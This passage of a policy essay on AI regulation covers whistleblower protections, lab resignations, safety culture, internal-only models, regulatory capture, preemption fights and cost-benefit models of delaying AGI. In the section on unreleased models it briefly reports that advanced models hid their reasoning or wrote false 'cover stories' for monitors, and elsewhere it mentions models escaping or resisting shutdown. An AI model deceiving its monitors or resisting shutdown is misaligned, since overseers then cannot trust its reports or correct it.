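He's case also shows that disapproval works poorly if those who disapprove keep quiet. AI companies have sometimes given employees a financial reason to do so. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the agreements.

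California's SB 53 now bars labs from punishing some employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give each person who reports a concern monthly updates on their response.

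The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not qualify. Another California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but some of the worst dangers may not involve illegal conduct. Neither law would clearly protect someone who went to a journalist.

European law covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

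In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of a serious danger even if the company had broken no law. Workers could not sign these rights away.

It is hard to tell how much employees use these protections. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators, but they relied on securities law. The Midas Project's complaint under SB 53 came from outside the company. Employees may have complained privately, and California's attorney general must begin publishing anonymised summaries of such complaints in 2027.

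### Leaving, signing and leaking

The employees who have drawn the most attention used none of these channels. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving but wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because she feared advertising in ChatGPT would lead the company to manipulate its users.

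Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over superintelligence. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), and Senator Sanders responded by promising the bill he introduced later that month. Coxon's decision to leave the industry makes his sincerity easier to believe, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

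He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed how much is at stake. People at Anthropic understand the stakes, in his account, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first (Financial Express, *'I resigned from Anthropic'*, 2026). If he is right about Anthropic, teaching researchers about the danger won't necessarily slow them down. Tan's model gives the same result when each lab believes it is the careful one.

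*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, unlike earlier resignations, this one drew public support from important staff who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to find one, though he thought the risk from present models was low. At most companies, a senior employee could not say anything like this in public and keep the job, so Anthropic's culture does seem to tolerate dissent.

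Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, found that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post. They attribute the surge both to the post and to lab leaders' calls for a slowdown, which began within days. It isn't possible to say how much each contributed, or whether Coxon influenced the leaders.

By signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter to the US government, many employees had already shown in July that they would support a limit on the pace of AI. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now at Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Under McAdams's theory, this common knowledge is valuable because a researcher who privately favours a limit may stay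 silent for fear of being alone. More than 1,200 signatures make that fear much harder to sustain.

The number of people who signed the letter overstates how much they agree. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response, but he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Zvi attributes the letter's success to careful wording that didn't commit anyone to a particular view of the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Meta declined to comment.

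*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on Axios's conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

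Mills doesn't name these sources or specify how many employees "many" means, and two dozen people are a small part of two large companies. But the complaints fit what Hubinger has said under his own name. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

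The companies are debating whether to keep their best models for internal use, which would mean that almost no one but employees could see what those models do. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. A congressional hearing could give some employees a safer way to speak than an anonymous interview.

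### Recruits who explain their choice

Resignations are a crude way for staff to influence a lab. Amodei takes a gentler approach by asking recruits to tell rivals why they chose Anthropic, and he calls the result a "Race to the Top". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that this effect is strongest when the most responsible company is also in the lead. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

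Competition for researchers should lead labs to adopt cheap safety practices. If a lab hiring 100 researchers at $2 million a year each has to pay them 10% more because it lacks a safety practice they value, that costs it $20 million a year, so it would adopt any such practice that costs less. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising to let evaluators work inside the company. But in the earlier example, a lab earned $210 million by releasing a model one month early, and it would not give that up to save $20 million on salaries.

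Zvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits value. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to be responsible. A legal duty to publish safety practices would help with the first problem, because recruits and rivals could compare what the labs do instead of relying on what a candidate says about them.

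### Who stays behind

When a cautious researcher leaves a lab, the lab becomes slightly less cautious. More generally, Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so it loses the critics most likely to improve it.

Suppose 30 people in a team of 100 would object to an unsafe release. Ten of them resign, and the lab replaces them from a pool in which only one applicant in ten would object. The team now has 21 objectors instead of 30. A strong stigma against AI work could make this worse, because it would drive away the people who care most about being respectable.

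The history of the labs suggests that researchers who leave can have large and unexpected effects. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and built a company that takes the danger more seriously. But they also added a competitor, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more competitors make AGI more dangerous. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling superintelligence after the team's two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, went to Anthropic, so cautious people may be moving between labs more than they are leaving the industry. If so, how cautiously AGI is developed would depend increasingly on which lab wins.

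Coxon gained a very large public audience but gave up any influence he had inside Anthropic. Whistleblower laws reduce the need to make that choice by letting people object without losing their jobs.

### Safety culture and fear of punishment

Aviation and nuclear power have spent decades trying to build a safety culture, in which staff at every level put safety first and readily admit mistakes. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues surveyed workers at 97% of American nuclear plants for *Exploring the Relationship between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (2014). Plants with a stronger safety culture tended to do better on other measures of safety. This doesn't prove that the culture caused the results, since people at a well-run plant may feel better about their workplace.

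Rules can make a company document safety procedures without making safety part of its culture. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress ordered an expert review of the company. The panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had formal safety procedures but that many employees did not understand them, and some doubted they could report problems without retaliation. The same could easily happen in the AI industry. Anthropic's separate compliance framework may be an early sign, and Zvi suspects that a company like xAI or Meta could game any required risk report without much difficulty.

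Fear of punishment can also stop people from reporting mistakes. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report unsafe incidents to it, but pilots were wary because it could also suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

Denmark went further in 2001 by passing a law that let air traffic controllers report their own errors confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who described the change for the Danish air traffic service. Controllers had presumably been making most of these errors all along without reporting them.

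One reason to be careful with criminal penalties for individuals is that they could discourage people from reporting safety problems. The AI Agent Accountability Act could send executives to prison, and Representative Ro Khanna is planning a bill with personal criminal penalties. Such penalties might deter executives, but an engineer who discovers that a model has escaped may wonder whether reporting it would lead to a prosecution. A lawyer would probably advise the engineer to say as little as possible.

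NASA's scheme passes reports of crimes on to the authorities, and the Danish law excluded gross negligence from its protection. An AI law could similarly reserve prison for people who knowingly run a forbidden project, hide an incident or lie about it, and protect engineers who promptly report honest mistakes.

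## How deterrence is escaped or reversed

If a penalty makes engineers afraid to speak up, the regulator will know less than it did before. Labs may also respond to AI rules by moving elsewhere, keeping their best models to themselves or lobbying to change the law. A government that restrains its companies may continue building the same technology for its military.

### Moving the work abroad

The export controls on encryption that programmers defied in the 1990s also show how far practice can differ from the law when one country restrains its own companies. The weaker software that American firms sold abroad was normally limited to 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days, using idle time on about 120 computers, to break a message encrypted by the export version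 of Netscape's browser.

Foreign customers who wanted stronger encryption than US export controls allowed could buy it elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American companies also moved some of the work abroad. That January RSA Data Security, a Californian firm, announced an Australian subsidiary where two local programmers would write strong encryption for it to sell outside the United States. The controls also exempted printed matter, so supporters of the encryption program PGP sent its source code to Europe as a book, and volunteers scanned it back into a computer.

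The export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary software, which was much of what the intelligence agencies wanted. But they also weakened security at home, because some companies preferred to sell one weak version everywhere. In 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys.

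A limit on frontier training would be much harder to evade this way, because a lab that left the United States would still need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the US government already decides which foreign buyers may have them. That decision depends largely on where the buyer has its headquarters, so Congress would have to make chip licences conditional on compliance with the training limit as well. Finished models are more like PGP, because anyone with the weights can copy them across a border.

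Labs also have a reason to exaggerate how readily they would leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites several warnings that they might. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he backed down within days, and the company later signed the code of practice. Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas, though its complaint was about electricity, not safety rules. A lab that left Europe would still be subject to the AI Act if it sold its models there.

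### Rivals who keep racing

Restraint at home can fail even if no lab moves abroad. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (March 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that America's enemies won't slow down when it does. Anthropic accepts part of this. According to Quartz (2026), the company argued in June that a pause by one lab would only change who leads. It said a credible slowdown would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. It also said that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

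Whether two powers could keep to such a deal depends on how much they fear disaster. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, treats the race as a game in which each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. Let W be what the winner gains at the loser's expense, D the harm a catastrophe does to each side, and q the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If the rival pauses, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD and pausing is worth nothing, so pausing is better once q exceeds W / (W + D). If D is nine times W, that threshold is 10%, and Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at least that high.

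If the rival builds, however, building is better than pausing by (1 − q)W, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. Tan's model gives the same result for a rival that is certain to deploy. So when the danger is high, each side wants to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

A rule in one country does little to create that trust. The main difficulty is that violations can be kept secret. The American lead over China is probably less than a year, so a violation that stayed hidden that long could change which country is ahead.

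### Models that never go on sale

A rule that applies when a lab releases a model gives the lab a reason not to release it. Suppose the law requires 90 days of testing before release but doesn't restrict internal use. For those 90 days, the lab can't sell its best model but can use it to build the next one.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared four sets of rules and found gaps of this kind in all of them. The widest was in a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would forbid developers to deploy a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Officials could demand the code and weights of an internal model, but they would first have to know it existed.

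California and New York laws cover internal use. A lab must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Regulators also learn little from a quarterly summary about a model that the lab retrains every day. In Europe, the code of practice requires a detailed report only when a developer puts a model on the market, so for a purely internal model, regulators mainly see the company's general framework. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act itself covers more, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but that reading remains untested.

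By August 2026, Anthropic was using "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains models that it doesn't intend to release. It also admitted it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. Customers and independent researchers, who often find problems that a lab has missed, had no access to the model.

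By November both labs were debating whether to make this a general strategy. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a middle course in which companies would offer the models only through certain business, scientific and mathematical applications. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased version of Claude had just helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and outsiders learned what it could do because Anthropic chose to announce the result.

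The need for revenue limits how far a lab can avoid rules that begin at release by keeping its models internal. Anthropic can't meet its $895 billion of spending commitments without customers. But it could sell last year's model while using this year's to develop the next. That would provide the revenue its investors expect and keep the newest model outside those rules.

### Limits for companies, weapons for the state

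Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that governments have poor incentives to guard against long-term, global dangers and strong incentives to develop AI for their own purposes. He therefore expects them to restrain civilian uses of AI and race to build AI weapons.

Nuclear history partly fits the pattern of regulation deterring civilian projects but not military ones. The United States had more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, while its utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Weak demand for power and high interest rates contributed to those cancellations, so regulation doesn't fully explain them. AI law also separates civilian from military use. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop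 two limits on military use.

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that if safety campaigners persuade Washington that AI is too powerful for private companies, the government will take over the research for military purposes instead of regulating it to a halt. He adds that it will probably hire the same researchers.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* replies that a worried government might still do more for safety than for speed. The commenter estimates that $0.1 billion a year is spent on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities, so a government could multiply safety spending many times over but would struggle even to double capabilities spending. Private investment has grown a great deal since then, which strengthens the argument. The argument doesn't address the worry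 about secrecy, because a classified project would be out of reach of customers, shareholders and most auditors.

Governments have also cut back their weapons. The American nuclear stockpile had fallen to 3,748 warheads by 2023, 88% below its peak, after the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed on limits they could verify. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which was much easier to hide than missiles. Military AI falls somewhere between missiles and biological weapons, since inspectors can count large data centres but can't easily tell what a model inside one is for.

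### Rules that only giants can afford

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before it called for a slowdown.

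Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei mean what they say, but a rule can entrench the company that proposed it even if the company had good motives. An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, warns that excessive regulation could protect today's largest companies by "freezing competition in place".

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) studied how the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, affected the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

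The usual reply is that AI rules exempt small developers. Amodei would require testing only above a compute threshold, and only for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could hasten those dangers. He also wants protection against political favouritism in decisions to block a model. A training run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If an audit cost $5 million, it would add less than 4% to that cost.

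So the threshold protects a start-up that builds small models, and the fee alone shouldn't stop one that wants to reach the frontier. Delay could be a bigger obstacle, because a large lab can live on revenue from existing products while it waits for approval, but a new company may run out of money.

Some people who fear AGI might not mind a rule that kept new labs out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a race with fewer competitors is less dangerous, so such a rule could improve safety but raise prices for customers. Legislators have to decide how large a price increase to accept for that safety, and shouldn't leave the decision to the incumbents.

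### Slower labs that are no more careful

Landau-Taylor's second objection applies even if the military stays away. He says campaigners want onerous rules to "buy time" but can't explain why slower labs would take more care. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a delay could leave AGI to a less competent government. He also blames campaigners for earlier acceleration, since their warnings about AI's power inspired the founding of OpenAI.

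Several commenters on LessWrong reply that the extra time is mainly for technical research on controlling AI, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. Gan's model depends on the same assumption. One of Landau-Taylor's critics doubts that even a century would be enough. Landau-Taylor wrote in January 2025 that there was no particular reason to expect superintelligence soon, but events since have made that claim much harder to defend.

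His objection is stronger against paperwork than against limits on pace. If a lab has 100 safety researchers and each spends one day a week on compliance documents, it loses the work of 20. The requirement reduces harm overall only if the documents prevent more harm than those 20 people could. A minimum share of compute for safety research avoids this problem because it takes resources from other work.

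### The political reaction

Any of these rules can also provoke enough opposition to defeat it. Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, argues that states deregulate because they fear one another. Each believes it must give up oversight to win the AI race, and each one that loosens its rules gives the others another reason to do so. President Trump repealed his predecessor's AI order, calling it a threat to American leadership. In 2023, China dropped a plan to license generative AI services before launch, though it kept strict controls on content. Abiri admits the Chinese evidence is circumstantial, because Beijing makes its decisions in private.

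Abiri considers it pointless to sacrifice regulation for a technical lead because such leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He adds that good rules often help innovation, as environmental standards helped electric cars. This is a reasonable defence of audits or clear liability law, but not of limits on the pace of development, which are meant to slow labs down.

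In the United States, the fight has been mostly about federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The White House then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed that December, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the commission has the power to invalidate state AI laws, according to Broadband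 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

A lawsuit can weaken a rule before any court decides the case, as happened with Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The act had little to do with AGI and mainly concerned discrimination by systems that help choose who gets a job or a loan. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies on giving people notice. EPIC says the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

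As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan's rewrite would let stronger state laws stand, and Zvi notes that Amodei also opposes broad preemption. The industry wants uniform rules, and Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, says conflicting state rules burden small firms most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Both spoke on a panel that Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, and neither sounded confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law soon.

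Companies and their investors can also try to change who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political network that favours light federal rules, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than ten hours. The network's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's political arm raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

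Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them won, compared with ten of the 17 backed by Public First, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These figures make Leading the Future look more effective than it was, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks also stayed out of most general-election contests. The November results are therefore weak evidence of what their money can do.

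In the clearest test, a June primary in New York, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and other legislators may take his defeat as a warning. But OpenAI's employees protested the attack so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. In Florida, Leading the Future spent $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI rules anyway.

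Most voters are on the other side. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). One of Leading the Future's first adverts, for a Texas Republican, didn't mention AI. But blocking a law takes much less support than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a safety bill backed by every Democrat in the new Congress would still need four Republicans.

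### Which failures better design can fix

The neglect of internal models is the easiest problem to correct. A legislature can impose duties from the start of training and define "extensive" internal use by the amount of compute a model uses, which an auditor can measure. Regulatory capture is the next easiest. Thresholds already help, and a levy based on revenue could fund audits so that a new lab would pay less than Google.

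Lawmakers can reduce wasted effort by requiring labs to produce fewer documents and make more changes to how they use their chips and staff. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to regulate well later. That would spare labs some useless work, but it works only if the government recognises when to regulate and still has time to act.

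Well-designed regulation can only partly prevent relocation. Conditions on chip exports could keep American labs from moving abroad to escape a training limit, as long as most advanced chips depend on American technology. Foreign rivals are harder to restrain, because no domestic law can assure them that everyone else has stopped. That requires an agreement and a way to verify it. Military racing is even harder to prevent, because the government would have to restrict itself and let someone inspect its most secret projects.

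Political reversal is the hardest failure to prevent through drafting, because one Congress can't stop the next from repealing its laws. Congress can make a complete reversal harder by leaving stronger state laws in place, because opponents would then have to win in the states as well as in Washington.

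## Reducing the danger without losing the benefits

Some people want to repeal AI rules because they would profit from it, but others have a better reason. A rule that delays AGI also delays the cures and cheaper goods that AGI might bring. Delay pays when

Δp × V > B

Here Δp is how much the delay reduces the probability of catastrophe, V is the value a catastrophe would destroy, and B is the benefits people lose while they wait.

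Suppose AGI would bring the same benefit every year for the next 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. Waiting a year gives up one of those 50 years of benefit, so the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 2 percentage points. Discounting future benefits at 3% a year raises that threshold to nearly 4 points, because it shrinks the later years more than the first. Counting what people already have lowers the threshold, since a catastrophe would destroy that too. If what they have is worth as much as AGI's benefits, the threshold without discounting is 1 point.

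In Gan's model, the common rule that delays arrival by at most a year easily passes the 2-point test, cutting the risk by 28 points, from 75% to 47%. But the case for waiting depends as much on how quickly researchers learn as on how dangerous AGI is. If the danger starts at only 10%, and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the delay gains 1 point and fails the test.

### How much risk the benefits justify

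In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking to raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. His answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
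|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula values the future at 325 units without AI and 342 with it. Infinite consumption would raise the value only to 350, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. Extra years of life don't lose value this way, so halving the death rate would raise it to 458.

Jones compares using AI now with never using it. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause is sometimes worthwhile.

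*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Some sectors will be unable to stop using the technology once they adopt it. The longer no disaster occurs, the less likely one becomes, so the safest sectors should adopt first and the others should follow as confidence grows.

They also find that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. Suppose a new technology produces 20% more than the old one, but after a disaster it does damage worth twice its output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 5%. If the new technology grows at 3%, a sector should adopt it when the yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster is below 0.21%. If it grows at 4%, the limit falls to 0.13%. Faster growth also makes the damage grow faster, and it makes the distant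 future so valuable that losing a few early years of the new technology hardly matters.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) shows that this assumption matters a great deal. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, and can stop using it when they find one, faster adoption may be better. That is a good argument for releasing a chatbot, but a weak one for releasing a system that might resist being switched off.

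The philosopher Nick Bostrom is willing to accept much more risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any x below 97%.

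But 97% is the limit only if the alternative is never to launch. If safety work reduces the risk over time, Bostrom's formula for the best wait in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 2.5% and 0.07%. The table applies this to a slow rate of learning and to roughly the rate that Gan assumes.

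| Initial risk | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 64% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 9 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 75% | 13 years | 3.4 years |

In the case with a 20% risk and slow learning, developers following Bostrom's rule would launch after eight months, with nearly a 19% chance of killing everyone. Waiting another year would cut that chance by less than 2 percentage points, while ordinary causes would kill about 2.5% of people during that year.

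The three answers differ because they include different effects of waiting. Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Acemoglu and Lensman include learning but not longer lives, so the only loss they count from delay is output. Bostrom includes both, and the deaths that AI might prevent make him less willing to wait.

Bostrom leaves out future generations and acknowledges that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the AI accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. If future people count, V becomes enormous, and the main risk of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that a safe superintelligence could reduce most of those other dangers. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put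 the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, or about 0.03% a year. If that were the only other danger and AGI would remove it, a year's delay would need to cut AI's own risk by only about 0.03 percentage points, a sixtieth of the earlier requirement. People who agree on every forecast can therefore still disagree about whether to wait, depending on how much weight they give future generations.

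Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He argues that researchers will learn most once they can study the real system. That is plausible, but in Tan's model a lab close to winning is under the most pressure to deploy, so a late pause would probably need a common rule that governments had agreed on beforehand.

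### Slowing AI with bad rules

The 2022 LessWrong post *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* proposed slowing AI through deliberate overregulation. Its author feared extinction but wanted campaigners to talk to politicians about bias and lost jobs instead. A government committee would have to approve every advanced model, universities would put AI papers through an onerous ethics review, and campaigners would use each accident to demand more bureaucracy.

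Large labs could afford the paperwork more easily than small safety groups. The strategy also relies on misleading people about its purpose, which would make later warnings about extinction harder to believe. A year after the post, its author preferred requiring that developers be able to explain how their systems work and that the systems pass safety tests. The author also wanted an eventual cap on training compute that would fall as methods improved.

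Nuclear power is the best-known case of regulation holding back a useful technology. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff found that the real cost of building an American reactor rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for a coal plant. He attributed much of the increase to new safety and environmental requirements. Some of these arrived during construction, so builders had to redo finished work.

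Regulation was only part of the reason nuclear plants became more expensive to build. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that rise. However, some of the extra supervision existed to satisfy regulators, so these figures don't show exactly how much of the increase regulation caused.

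High interest rates make the causes even harder to separate. At 12% interest, a dollar that a utility borrows at the start of construction becomes a debt of $1.76 after five years and $3.11 after ten. If new rules delay completion from year five to year ten, both the rules and the interest rate are responsible for the extra $1.35. Poor management can also cause delays and raise costs. Two reactors in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate, although regulators had approved their standard design before full construction began.

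The losses from having less nuclear power are large. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, mostly by replacing coal. Winter and Bullock think regulatory barriers to building more reactors have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. That figure depends on the assumption that lighter regulation would have made reactors cheap. Germany provides more direct evidence, because it closed working reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) found that coal replaced much of the lost output, and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

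So heavy regulation probably can slow a technology for decades, as the forum post hoped. But a nuclear reactor can't do anything useful without a licensed site, whereas a lab can use an AI model without releasing it. A burdensome approval process for AI products could therefore deprive patients and businesses of useful tools while labs kept using unreleased models to build better ones.

### Aiming at the dangerous work

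A better rule would give up fewer benefits for the same reduction in risk. Thresholds on training compute already exempt small developers and can exempt narrow systems too. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train. That is far below the American threshold of 10^26 but slightly above the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would have prohibited the model unless governments made an exception.

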